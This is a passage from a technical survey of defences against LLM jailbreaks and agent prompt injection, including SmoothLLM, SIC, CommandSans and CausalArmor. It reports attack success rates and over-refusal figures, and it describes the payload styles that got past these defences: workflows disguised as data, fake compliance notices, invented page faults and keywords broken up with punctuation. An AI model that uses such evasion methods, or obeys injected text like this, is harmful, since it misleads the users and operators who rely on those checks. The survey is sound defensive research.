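A fluent jailbreak, such as a request wrapped in a story, works through its meaning, which a model can often recover despite several typos. Changing a few characters therefore doesn't reliably break the prompt, and changing many would make both the story and the request unreadable. With ten copies and 5% of characters altered, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of the rephrasing attack PAIR from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5, but only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. The formula does not predict these reductions, although they are useful.

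Altering more characters also makes the model less accurate on ordinary tasks. PIQA is a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, so guessing scores 50%. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and to 64.3% with swaps. Exact details are even easier to lose. If 5% of the characters in the supplier's invoice change, a 20-character account number stays intact in only about 36% of copies, and SmoothLLM's answer comes from just one of the copies.

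Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. This variant matched the undefended model's performance on ordinary instructions. Taken literally, the rule would undo the defence, because if a GCG suffix failed on every altered copy, the vote would find no jailbreak and the model would answer the original prompt with the suffix intact. But they report similar robustness for this variant, so the version they tested may differ from the one they describe.

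### Allowing for attacks that survive

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* tested whether attacks stop working after k changes. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and levelled off above zero. The paper therefore assumes only that a suffix still works in at most a fraction ε of the copies in which k or more of its characters have changed. The voting formula stays the same, but α is now at least (1 − ε) times the probability that k or more changes land on the suffix.

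In the paper's worked case, an operator wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 with a probability of at least 95%, and accepts ε = 5%. The fitted curve for swaps is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which is below 0.05 from k = 6 onwards. If SmoothLLM alters 24 characters of a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, at least six of the changes land on the suffix about 98% of the time. α is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.98, about 0.93. The paper suggests ten copies, but its formula gives 98.6% with three.

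The certificate applies only to suffixes that fail at least 95% of the time after six changes. The vote stops those suffixes with at least the computed probability. Only testing can show whether a new suffix meets this condition, and the paper's evidence comes from two attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters each.

The condition concerns a single suffix under many random alterations, whereas the measured curve averages over many suffixes. If 5% of suffixes survived every alteration and the rest survived none, the average would be 5%, as required, but the vote would stop only 95% of attacks, however many copies it used. The fitted curves level off at 1.3% for swaps and 4.3% for patches, as they would if a few attacks survived every alteration. A judge that sometimes mislabels harmless answers would have the same effect, so the curves alone can't show whether such attacks exist.

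### Semantic smoothing

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but replaces the random character changes with rewriting. A language model produces each copy by correcting the spelling, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting the prompt. A small trained network selects among these seven. It tends to select summaries and reformatting for attacks, and lighter changes such as spelling correction for ordinary prompts.

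Ji and colleagues tested the method with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, an attack that refines hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. For Vicuna, using attacks prepared against the undefended model on 50 harmful requests, they report:

| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | Score on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
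| Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% |

Semantic smoothing preserved nearly all of the model's usefulness and stopped more of the fluent attacks than SmoothLLM did. PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42% when they attacked the defended model directly.

SmoothLLM's calculation cannot supply a certificate for this method. It compares the altered suffix with the original character by character and uses the exact probability of each number of changes. A summary has a different length from the original and may share few words with it, so the number of changed characters is not clearly defined. No one can specify in advance how likely a language model is to produce each possible summary. A better measure of distance would not solve the problem, because the transformations are meant to preserve meaning, and a fluent attack works through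 its meaning.

Paraphrasing a gibberish suffix can turn part of its payload into readable text instead of removing it. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. In 17 cases the suffix disappeared. In the other 83 it became a readable instruction, most often to give the answer in a particular format or as computer code. Evaluators who saw one of the model's answers and two paraphrased prompts picked the matching prompt 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the readable instructions had captured some of the gibberish's effect.

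Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches by damaging each copy and then repairing it with one of the same seven transformations. They also prove a theorem that covers any vote of this kind, including semantic smoothing. A vote stops an attack with probability at least 1 − δ if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For ten copies and δ = 5%, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but under the exact voting formula about 0.70 is enough. The theorem converts the success rate for one copy into a success rate for the vote, but gives no way to find the rate for one copy. Lin and colleagues assume that α rises at least in proportion to the share of the text altered, and that the repair step makes it rise faster. Whether either assumption holds for a new attack also has to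 be measured.

### Scoring several trimmed versions

SENTINEL, the system in *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also compares several versions of one prompt, but it scores them without having the model answer each one. It uses the model's answer to the original prompt instead. If a prompt is worded as a request for a poem but the answer begins to explain how to make a bomb, the parts of the prompt that match the answer reveal the actual request.

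SENTINEL runs at intervals while the model is generating its answer:

1. It compares short passages of the prompt with short passages of the answer so far, using the model's internal representations, and gives each token a score for how well its passages match.
2. It drops all tokens below a cut-off score. Different cut-offs produce different trimmed versions of the prompt and answer, and it keeps a few that are unlike each other.
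3. It scores each version for harmfulness by measuring how far the model's internal activity points in the "refusal direction", which is the average difference between the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts.
4. If the average score is above a threshold, it stops the answer and adds a refusal.

On HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, SENTINEL reduced GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 90% to 4%, PAIR's from 67% to 2% and AutoDAN's from 90% to 0.7%. Vicuna-7B remained somewhat more exposed, with PAIR still succeeding 7.3% of the time. Mistral's refusal rate on ordinary prompts rose only from 0.5% to 1.6%, but on OR-Bench, a set of questions near the line between safe and harmful, it rose from 1.7% to 24.7%. With Circuit Breaker, a competing defence that changes the model itself, the refusal rate on those questions was 67.9%. SENTINEL's rate is lower, but it would still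 turn away many legitimate users with sensitive questions.

The trimming seems to matter as well as the averaging. When Chen and colleagues replaced the matching scores with random ones, the system often misclassified jailbreaks as harmless. But averaging can miss a harmful request that is clear in only one version, because the other versions may pull the average below the threshold. Erase-and-check would reject the prompt on the basis of that one version.

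SENTINEL has no certificate, so the evidence for it comes from tests. In one, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker full access to Vicuna and optimised suffixes to make the words of the harmful request score lower than irrelevant words. These attacks succeeded 3% to 6.7% of the time. Suffixes that hid the request often led the model to give off-topic or gibberish answers, and when the answers stayed on topic, the request became easy to find. The attacks targeted only the token scores, so the test doesn't show how well the refusal-direction score, which determines whether SENTINEL stops the answer, would withstand a direct attack.

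## Soft Instruction Control: rewriting a text and then checking the result

Soft Instruction Control (SIC) cleans a text and then checks the cleaned version before the main model reads it. Erase-and-check, SmoothLLM and SENTINEL, which all defend against jailbreaks, don't do this. Walter and colleagues designed SIC for agents that call tools, and published it in October 2025 (revised January 2026). Whenever a tool returns text, SIC rewrites the text to remove instructions, tests whether the rewriter worked, and runs a checker on the result. If either test fails, the agent stops.

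Like SENTINEL, SIC has no certificate. Its tests include attacks adapted to the defence and another group's evaluation on a different kind of task.

### The algorithm

SIC processes the output of one tool call at a time.

1. Append a canary to the text, such as an instruction to clean the windows.
2. Have the rewriter, a language model, remove every instruction. This can take one pass or several, but the operator fixes the number in advance.
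3. Look for the canary in the result. If it is still there, halt.
4. Ask the detector, a language model that answers only yes or no, whether the rewritten text contains an instruction. Optionally, split the text into chunks and ask the same question about each.
5. If any answer is yes, halt. Otherwise pass the rewritten text to the agent.

On the supplier's invoice, the rewriter should replace both the white line about account B and the canary with placeholders. The detector then finds no instruction, and the agent reads an invoice with an amount, a due date and account A. With one rewriting pass and the text not split into chunks, this takes two extra model calls for every tool output.

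The rewriter can mask, delete or rephrase an instruction. Walter and colleagues compared all three options on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B against one type of attack. Each reduced the attack success rate to zero, but masking preserved the most utility under attack and rephrasing the least. Some rephrased texts still looked enough like instructions to trigger the detector, and others had changed so much that the user's task was no longer clear.

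### Rewriting every text

The paper's abstract describes SIC as a loop that inspects a text, rewrites any instructions it finds, and repeats until the text is clean or the loop reaches a limit. In the method section, however, SIC makes a fixed number of passes over every text, suspicious or not, and runs the detector only afterwards.

The two designs differ in what happens when the detector misses an injection. If a text is rewritten only when the detector flags it, a missed injection reaches the agent unchanged. Walter and colleagues describe this as the weakness of defences that detect first and rewrite second, because an attacker only has to evade the detector. With unconditional rewriting passes, the injection also has to work after being rewritten. Running the detector only once, after the last pass, also avoids the errors that accumulate in a retry loop.

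Several passes could in principle remove what a single pass misses. Walter and colleagues tested one, two and three passes. More passes generally reduced utility on clean inputs, especially for GPT-4.1 mini, and slightly improved Qwen3-32B's utility under attack. One pass had already stopped every attack in that comparison, so they made it the default. If the first pass leaves a payload untouched, a second will usually produce nearly the same result, because it receives nearly the same text and Walter and colleagues ran all models at temperature 0, which removes almost all randomness.

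### What the canary shows

If the canary survives, the rewriter has failed to remove at least one instruction. It may not have performed its task, or it may have followed an instruction in the document to leave the text unchanged. Either way, there is little reason to trust the rest of its output, so halting makes sense.

A missing canary shows only that the rewriter removed one short, obvious command from a known place. The payload may be disguised or buried in a long report. One attack in the tests includes an instruction not to change anything between two tags. A rewriter that followed it literally would leave the payload in place but still delete the canary, which comes after the closing tag.

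How much a passed canary test lowers the risk of a remaining payload depends on how the rewriter tends to fail. Suppose it leaves the payload in 10% of attacked texts. In half of these failures it copies out the whole text, including the canary, so the test catches them. In the other half it removes the canary but misses the payload, so the text passes. Of every 100 attacked texts, 95 pass and 5 of those still contain a payload, which means the risk falls from 10% to about 5%. If the rewriter only fails by missing disguised payloads while removing the canary, the test catches none of the failures and the risk stays at 10%.

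The canary test does have an advantage over the detector, because a simple program can search for the canary's exact words, and instructions in the text can't influence that search. This works well with masking and deletion, but rephrasing could change the canary's wording while keeping its command, and the search would then miss it.

Known-answer detection, the technique behind DataSentinel, also uses a known instruction, but a model has to follow it rather than remove it. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) identifies a structural weakness in this technique that fine-tuning and adversarial training do not easily fix.

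### When both layers miss the same text

Suppose the rewriter leaves the payload in 10% of attacked texts, and the detector misses 10% of the payloads it is shown. If the two fail independently, both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of attacked texts. Multiplying miss rates like this is the usual argument for layered defences, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it holds only if the layers fail independently. The general formula is

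P(both fail) = P(rewriter fails) × P(detector fails, given that the rewriter failed).

The second factor is the detector's miss rate on the texts that the rewriter failed to clean, which are likely to be the harder cases. If the detector misses 40% of them, 4% of attacks get through. If it misses all of them because the same trick always defeats both, the full 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. The detector's average miss rate can be 10% in all three cases. To get the real figure, an operator has to run the detector on the rewriter's failures.

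When both layers are language models, their errors probably overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for shared companies and similar sizes. Replacing the rewriter and the detector with more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that coincide.

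Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A detector that checks a rewriter's work could likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself, although multiple-choice results are only indirect evidence of how models handle injected text.

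The problem is older than language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson, who measured how the assumption of independent failures broke down when programmers wrote several versions of the same program to guard against faults. It also cites a finding that models with more errors in common are worse at overseeing one another.

Direct measurements of layered safeguards are rare. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a stack of defences against jailbreaks. Attacks on the full six-layer stack succeeded 57.3% of the time, whereas results for the separate layers had predicted 47.3%. The prediction was based on the cases in which attacks had beaten every layer separately, so it did not assume that the layers were independent. A seven-layer version refused 83% of harmless prompts, but when the layers were tested separately, at least one layer refused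 60%. Combining the separate results therefore made the stack look both safer and more useful than it was. Much of the dependence between layers arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered whichever safeguard was in place.

SIC has a more specific source of overlap in what its two models are told to do. Walter and colleagues tell the rewriter to remove instructions and keep information, and the detector to look for a direct instruction as opposed to information. Using models from different vendors might remove some shared mistakes, but both models would still have to distinguish instructions from information.

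Even a joint miss rate of 1% offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting past both layers, an attacker who made 126 attempts would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

### Results with fixed attacks

Walter and colleagues tested SIC on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated environments and some tool outputs contain injected instructions. They used the banking, travel and Slack (workplace messaging) environments with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B. The attacks came from fixed templates. One imitates an urgent message from the user, another adds an order not to change the tagged text, and a third tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

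Attack success rates with SIC were at or near zero for every model and environment. Among the defences compared on GPT-4o, only SIC reached 0%. It also had the highest utility under attack. On clean inputs, however, its utility was 55.67%, compared with 70.10% for MELON, which re-runs the agent with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, had the highest clean utility at 79.38%, but 26.03% of attacks that imitated an urgent message from the user succeeded against it.

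SIC loses utility partly because legitimate documents also contain instructions. In an example from Walter and colleagues, SIC may turn "Please pay the amount" into "Payment can be made". Some models then fail to pay, although the user asked them to. On the supplier's invoice, the same rewrite could remove the attacker's line but leave the real bill unpaid.

Checking chunks separately caused more false alarms and so reduced utility further. It didn't improve security in these tests because the attack success rate was already zero without it.

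### Attacks that adapt to SIC

To test the detector by itself, Walter and colleagues built a simple automated attack. One model repeatedly rewrites an injected instruction, following hand-written advice on how to make it look less like an attack, until a judge model no longer flags it. These texts got past the detector in 99% of synthetic cases when it processed each text whole. Splitting the text into two or three chunks reduced this to 35%, and using both splits reduced it to 25%.

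The chunk results are a small example of dependent errors. If the two splits had failed independently, about 12% of texts would have got past both (35% × 35%), but the actual rate was twice that.

The same kind of attack succeeded against the full pipeline in only 4 of 144 scenarios (2.8%) on the banking tasks. Rewriting is probably the main reason, since many texts that the detector had missed no longer worked as instructions after being rewritten. This supports rewriting every text, because a system that rewrote only flagged texts would have passed nearly all of those missed texts to the agent unchanged. The low rate may also be partly due to the agent, which does not follow every injection it reads.

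The 2.8% comes from a small sample, so the true rate for this attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. More importantly, the search's only feedback came from a judge used in place of the detector, and it included no information about which texts survived the rewriter.

Walter and colleagues ran a stronger test with GPT-5 mini on a subset of AgentDojo. The attacker knows the whole system and develops a separate payload for each scenario using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful payloads, has a language model vary them, and tests the variants. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard, like Prompt Guard, are classifiers trained to recognise injections.

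| Defence | Attack succeeds | Median queries when it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI's detector | 81% | 81 |
| Prompt Guard | 75% | 45 |
| MELON | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 49% | 82 |
| SIC | 15% | 126 |

SIC reduced the attack success rate by four-fifths compared with no defence, and successful attacks took about twice as many queries. The next best defence let through more than three times as many attacks as SIC. Small differences in the table, such as the six points between Protect AI's detector and no defence, are probably noise.

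Walter and colleagues call the setting unrealistic, because few attackers know a system completely, but useful as a worst case. The 15% is better read as a lower bound on the worst case, because it counts only the payloads that this search found within its budget. A longer search, or one by skilled people, might find more, as has happened with other defences. Walter and colleagues aim to make attacks less reliable and require more resources. They do not claim complete protection, which systems such as CaMeL pursue by restricting an agent's actions.

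### Payloads without commands

Walter and colleagues found three main patterns among the attacks that got past SIC.

Some payloads present a workflow as data. The text looks like a configuration record or a test specification, and lists a task with its recipient and content. It contains no instructions, but the agent turns the record into a tool call. The rewriter may even preserve these payloads, because it is instructed to keep structured text such as lists and code blocks.

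Other payloads imitate official notices, announcing that a policy is in force or that a compliance procedure has begun and listing the steps involved. The agent treats the notice as having the authority of a system prompt, even though the notice is mostly worded as a description.

The remaining pattern is a false report of a fault, for instance that a page has failed to load and that its content is available at another address. Fetching that content then looks like a necessary part of the user's own task.

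A detector of imperatives can answer correctly and still miss all of these payloads, because the text may contain no direct instruction. The rewriter is meant to turn instructions into information, but these payloads are already written as information, so they can come through any number of passes unchanged. The rewriter still removes the canary, which is a plain command, so the canary's absence doesn't show that the payload is gone. For texts like these, the detector probably misses close to 100% of the rewriter's failures, so the second layer adds almost no protection.

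Walter and colleagues suggest banning structured tool calls and executable code from outside text. This would address the workflows stated as data, but not notices or invented faults written in ordinary prose, and it would somewhat hinder agents that routinely read configuration files. Walter and colleagues also suggest giving the detector more context, because these payloads look harmless in isolation and take effect only in combination with the agent's task and tools. However, a detector that reads more untrusted text is more exposed to injection, and it may overlook the relevant part.

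### Tasks that need instructions from files

AgentDojo mostly measures whether an agent resists instructions in tool outputs, but programming agents often have to follow such instructions, for example when a README explains how to build the software. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested SIC and five other defences on tasks like this. Several of these researchers work at CISPA, the German research centre where Walter is also based, but none of them helped design SIC.

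They adapted 89 tasks that agents carry out with terminal commands. For each task, they removed a necessary detail from the user's request and placed it as a cue somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a code comment or the output of a command. Next to the cue they placed a distractor, an unrelated request that the agent should ignore. In one task, the user wants to recover records from a damaged database. The cue identifies the corrupted file and includes a request to repair it, and the distractor is a request to save the operating system's kernel version.

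The SIC set-up used masking, one pass and no chunks:

| Agent's model | Distractor carried out, no defence | With SIC | Task completed, no defence | With SIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65% | 3% | 36% | 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 42% | 10% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 40% | 4% | 27% | 3% |

SIC blocked most of the distractors, but it also prevented most of the requested work. The defended GPT-5.4 mini figures come from a single run, but the other two models show the same pattern over three runs. This happens because the rewriter receives the tool's output without the user's request, so it cannot tell which of two instructions belongs to the task. On the database task, SIC working as designed would mask both, including the one needed for the task.

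Mavali and colleagues also tested PromptArmor, which rewrites only the texts that its detector flags. They gave it the same rewriter and detector prompts as SIC, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of rewriting every text. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent completed 28% of tasks under PromptArmor and 1% under SIC, but under PromptArmor it also carried out 43% of the distractors. Rewriting every text therefore suppresses instructions much more strongly, but it also removes far more of the ones the agent needs.

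Repeating the user's request after every tool output did surprisingly well here. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent completed 30% of tasks and carried out 15% of distractors. But the distractors were harmless and were not adapted to any defence. On AgentDojo, where the injected text was written to take over the agent, Walter and colleagues found that attacks often succeeded against the same reminder in some environments.

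SIC is therefore better suited to tasks that don't depend on instructions in the input text. An agent that summarises customer reviews loses little if SIC removes every instruction from them, but an agent that sets up software from a repository may be unable to work without the setup instructions.

### Halting or keeping the original

When a check fails, SIC halts the agent. If the detector recognises a payload that survived rewriting, the payload does no harm, but the user's task fails. False alarms make the task fail too, and they can easily outnumber real attacks.

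Suppose one supplier email in 1,000 contains an attack, and the check stops 90% of the attacked emails and 2% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 emails, it stops 90 attacked ones and 1,998 clean ones, so about 96% of the stops are false alarms. Stopping emails is still worthwhile if a payment to the wrong account does more than about 22 times as much harm as interrupting a legitimate one. That seems likely for bank transfers but not for an agent that sorts newsletters.

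In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for agent skills. Some agents save a successful procedure as a skill and reuse it in later tasks. If the original task included a harmful step, such as sending private configuration files to an outside address, that step can end up in an otherwise useful skill. A later user's innocent request may then trigger it.

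Their system, SafeEvolve, audits each new skill before adding it to the agent's library:

1. A critic, which is a language model, gives the skill a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages.
2. A second model deletes those passages or narrows rules that are too general. It may not add any safeguards or other new content.
3. The critic scores the edited skill. The edit replaces the original only if the skill still loads and its risk score has fallen.
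4. The system makes at most two attempts. If neither produces a valid version with a lower score, the original skill enters the library with the audit record attached.

SafeEvolve's check in step 3 is weaker than SIC's. SIC requires its detector to find no instructions, whereas SafeEvolve accepts any reduction in risk, so an edit that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7 would pass. The same critic also marks the unsafe passages and judges the edits that remove them, so if it overlooks a passage on the first reading, it may well overlook it again.

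SafeEvolve reduces the risk of passing on the original by continuing to monitor the skill. It ranks skills by estimated usefulness minus risk, so a poor audit makes later use less likely. It also retires a skill after two harmful uses, or once its effective risk reaches 0.6. The risk threshold should remove many of the worst skills at the next round of maintenance, so continued use of the original is mainly a concern for skills with moderate or underestimated risk.

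Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw, an agent framework, with two methods of creating skills. After a series of malicious and harmless tasks, they cleared everything except the skill library and gave the agent new, harmless tasks. Without a defence, the agent did something harmful in 32 of 150 tasks (21.3%). With SafeEvolve, this fell to 6 of 150 (4%), but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that replays harmless tasks before accepting an edit, and can temporarily quarantine the original skill, kept completion at 52% with 8 harmful cases.

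The rewriting accounts for only part of the improvement. When Mao and colleagues removed the deletion step, harmful cases rose from 6 to 11, still far below 32, so much of the reduction apparently came from risk-based ranking and retirement. SecureClaw, a competing defence based on fixed security rules, had 7 harmful cases and completed 60% of the harmless tasks. The counts are too small to rank the defences by safety, but SecureClaw's advantage in completed tasks is large.

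Even with SafeEvolve, a separate judge model rated 18.8% of the skills written during the experiment as unsafe, down from 37.4%. Keeping a skill after a failed repair makes sense only when the system can observe the harm and withdraw the skill in time. A SIC-protected agent reads an email once and may act on it immediately, so withdrawing the text afterwards may be too late. If an agent that pays invoices had saved a fraudulent payment routine as a skill, SafeEvolve's rule on harmful uses would retire it only after the second wrong payment.

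## Removing suspicious passages: CommandSans, CausalArmor and CodeSentinel

SIC rewrites every text and halts the agent if a detector still finds an instruction in the result. CommandSans, CausalArmor and CodeSentinel remove or rewrite only particular passages and let the work continue. They differ most in what happens afterwards. CommandSans passes on the remaining text, and CausalArmor has the agent choose a new action and executes it, both without another check. CodeSentinel can parse the edited code again to check that it is still valid code.

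### A tagger that cannot follow instructions

CommandSans, published in October 2025 by researchers at ETH Zurich and the security company Snyk, is a small classifier with 279 million parameters. It labels each token in a tool's output as part of an instruction to an AI system or not. The sanitiser then deletes the tokens labelled as instructions. In the supplier's invoice, it should delete the white line about account B but keep "please pay by 30 June", because that request is meant for the human reader.

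Like the sentence scorer of Datta and colleagues, the tagger can mislabel a text but can't follow instructions in it, because it produces only labels and was never trained to carry out requests. *CommandSans* contrasts this with GPT-4, which was told to mark the instructions in an email but followed a sentence in the email telling it to skip certain passages, and returned the email unmarked.

The tagger deletes harmless instructions to AI systems as well as malicious ones, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them. The conference abstract of *CommandSans* calls this an over-approximation. It also makes training easier, since the first version could be trained on 4,000 harmless samples in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions to AI systems.

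For comparison, the designers trained a similar tagger to find malicious injections. On SEP, a benchmark that hides an unrelated question or task in a text, this tagger reduced the attack success rate from 68% to 65%, while CommandSans reduced it to 9%. An unrelated question is not malicious in itself, so this tagger had little to find. However, the two taggers were trained on different data, so the difference in what they were trained to find may not explain the whole gap.

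SEP also includes each text as it was before the insertion, so the cleaned text can be compared with the original. The two matched exactly in 82% of cases. In the others, the tagger had left part of the insertion behind or deleted something that belonged there. An operator cleaning a real email can't make this comparison because they don't have the original.

### How CommandSans performed

A later version, CommandSans\*, added synthetic tool outputs with injected instructions to the training data. On AgentDojo, using the attack that imitates an important message from the user, the two versions gave these results:

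| Main model | Attack succeeds, no defence | With CommandSans | With CommandSans\* | Clean tasks completed, no defence | With CommandSans\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

AgentDojo has 97 clean tasks, so the changes in utility are between four and eight tasks; one model gained and two lost. A detector that blocked the agent whenever it suspected an injection stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than 10% of the clean tasks.

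The additional training data did not help everywhere. On BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions hidden in emails, tables, news articles and code, CommandSans reduced the overall attack success rate on GPT-4o from 57.1% to 13.8%, but CommandSans\* only reduced it to 26.5%. On tables, attacks succeeded 11% of the time against CommandSans and 45% against CommandSans\*. Good results on one benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a different kind of document.

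On BIPIA's code questions, the two versions reduced attack success only slightly, from 35.5% to 35% and 33%. The designers found in the outputs that the tagger had removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. This was correct by the tagger's own definition, because the code was not an instruction to an AI system. *PARSE* (2026), which proposes a sanitiser for professional documents, also reports no known tests of CommandSans on injections written as ordinary professional prose with no instruction syntax.

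The designers also invited human experts to attack an email agent protected by the first version. The experts had the source code but not the tagger's weights. They could plant one email, and the interface showed which parts of it the tagger had deleted, so they could keep adjusting the text. With the defence, 2.82% of attempts succeeded, compared with 34.37% without it.

Two strategies got past the tagger. One broke up keywords with punctuation, which changed how the tagger tokenised them but left them readable to the agent. The other, which worked once in 360 submissions, presented the attacker's request as a third party's compliance rules. The designers accept this rewording as a limitation of detecting instructions, but their example also contains an explicit instruction to the email agent, which the tagger should have caught.

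The paper reports a success rate of 1.69% against CommandSans\*, which was trained after the study with random characters and tags added to the training text. The experts had developed their attacks against the earlier version, so this isn't a fresh adaptive test. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the claim that retraining stopped every successful variant of the punctuation attack, because it corresponds to about six successful attempts and the paper reports only one success by rewording. The study also doesn't cover an attacker who has the weights and could run an automated search like GCG against the tagger.

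### CausalArmor: cleaning what drives an action

CausalArmor, published by Google researchers and colleagues in February 2026, leaves a text alone until the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. It then estimates how much the user's request and each tool result contributed to that choice. For an action Y, a context C and a part X of that context, the influence of X is

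Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

Suppose the agent proposes to pay account B. A model gives this action a probability of 0.8 with the full context, 0.7 without the user's request, and 0.0001 without the supplier's email. The influence of the request is ln(0.8/0.7), about 0.13, and that of the email is ln(0.8/0.0001), about 9, so the proposed payment depends mainly on the email.

The defence works as follows:

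1. A smaller proxy model calculates these influences and divides them by the length of the action in tokens.
2. CausalArmor flags every tool result whose influence exceeds that of the user's request minus a margin τ. The default is τ = 0, and a larger τ flags more text.
3. A language model rewrites the flagged results to remove injected instructions. It receives the user's request and the definition of the proposed tool, so it has some basis for deciding what to keep.
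4. CausalArmor replaces the agent's own messages after the earliest flagged result with a placeholder.
5. The agent chooses a new action, and CausalArmor executes it.

Masking the earlier reasoning reduced the attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%, averaged over the models and attacks in the paper. *CausalArmor* also includes a test on DoomArena, in which an attacking model reads the conversation between a shopper and an agent and rewrites the product catalogue to suit it. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced the success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of clean tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. PIGuard, one of the classifiers compared with SIC, allowed 5.6% of attacks but reduced the share of clean tasks completed to 55.1%. The attacker tailors its text to the conversation but does not also try to keep the influence scores low, which would be harder.

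### The bound and what it assumes

CausalArmor comes with a bound on the probability that an attack succeeds. Let Y\* be the action the user wants, Y a malicious action, C′ the context after sanitisation, and S′ the sanitised passages within it. The proof makes two assumptions:

- Equation 7 assumes that if S′ were taken out of the context altogether, log P(Y\*) would still exceed log P(Y) by at least β, where β is positive.
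- Equation 8 assumes that the presence of S′ raises log P(Y\*) by at least γ more than it raises log P(Y), where γ is positive.

Adding the two gives log P(Y\* | C′) − log P(Y | C′) ≥ β + γ. Since P(Y\* | C′) is at most 1, P(Y | C′) is at most e^(−(β + γ)). With m possible malicious actions and T steps, the probability that the agent ever takes one is therefore at most

T × m × e^(−(β + γ)).

For 10 steps and 20 malicious actions, a combined margin of 10 limits the risk to about 0.9%. A margin of 5 gives a bound of 1.35, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

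The algebra is correct, but the proof assumes nearly all of its conclusion. Together, the assumptions amount to saying that the agent strongly prefers the right action after sanitisation, and the bound follows in a few lines. An operator would want to know whether the sanitiser achieves this.

Equation 7 is also doubtful for the invoice. Without the email, the agent has seen neither account A nor account B, so it has little reason to prefer paying A, and β is close to zero. The bound could still be useful if the cleaned email names A and not B, because γ would then be large. But the stated assumption, that the agent prefers the right action without the email, fits tasks where the user has supplied all the details.

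The bound does not cover missed attacks. If CausalArmor flags nothing, S′ is empty and raises neither probability, so equation 8 cannot hold for any positive γ. The paper's definition of m as the number of malicious tools is also a problem, because paying A and paying B use the same tool and differ only in the account number. Counting every possible wrong account as a separate action would make m enormous.

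CausalArmor tests neither assumption at run time. Calculating β would require knowing Y\*, the answer CausalArmor is meant to protect, and comparing it with every malicious alternative. The paper relies on benchmark evidence instead. For equation 7, it cites the agents' high success rates on clean tasks, which is indirect evidence because those tasks leave the documents in place. For equation 8, it shows that passages had much less influence after sanitisation, but acknowledges that this doesn't estimate γ for every malicious action.

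CausalArmor could run a weaker test at run time by calculating the influences again for the new action, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. If the sanitiser leaves the payload in the email and the agent again proposes to pay account B, CausalArmor makes the payment. The low success rates suggest that this was rare with the attacks tested.

### Influence is not permission

Paying account A would also depend heavily on the email, because the user never typed the account number. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Influence Is Not Authority*, using 24 matched cases. In each, the user authorised the same action and only the source of one necessary value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The influence score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than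 changing the action to an unauthorised one did.

CausalArmor's released code did not include the score, so Ahad and colleagues reconstructed it from the published description. They also looked at 29 privileged decisions in benchmark tasks without attacks. The user's request had the most influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in 16.7% of cases where the agent had to look it up.

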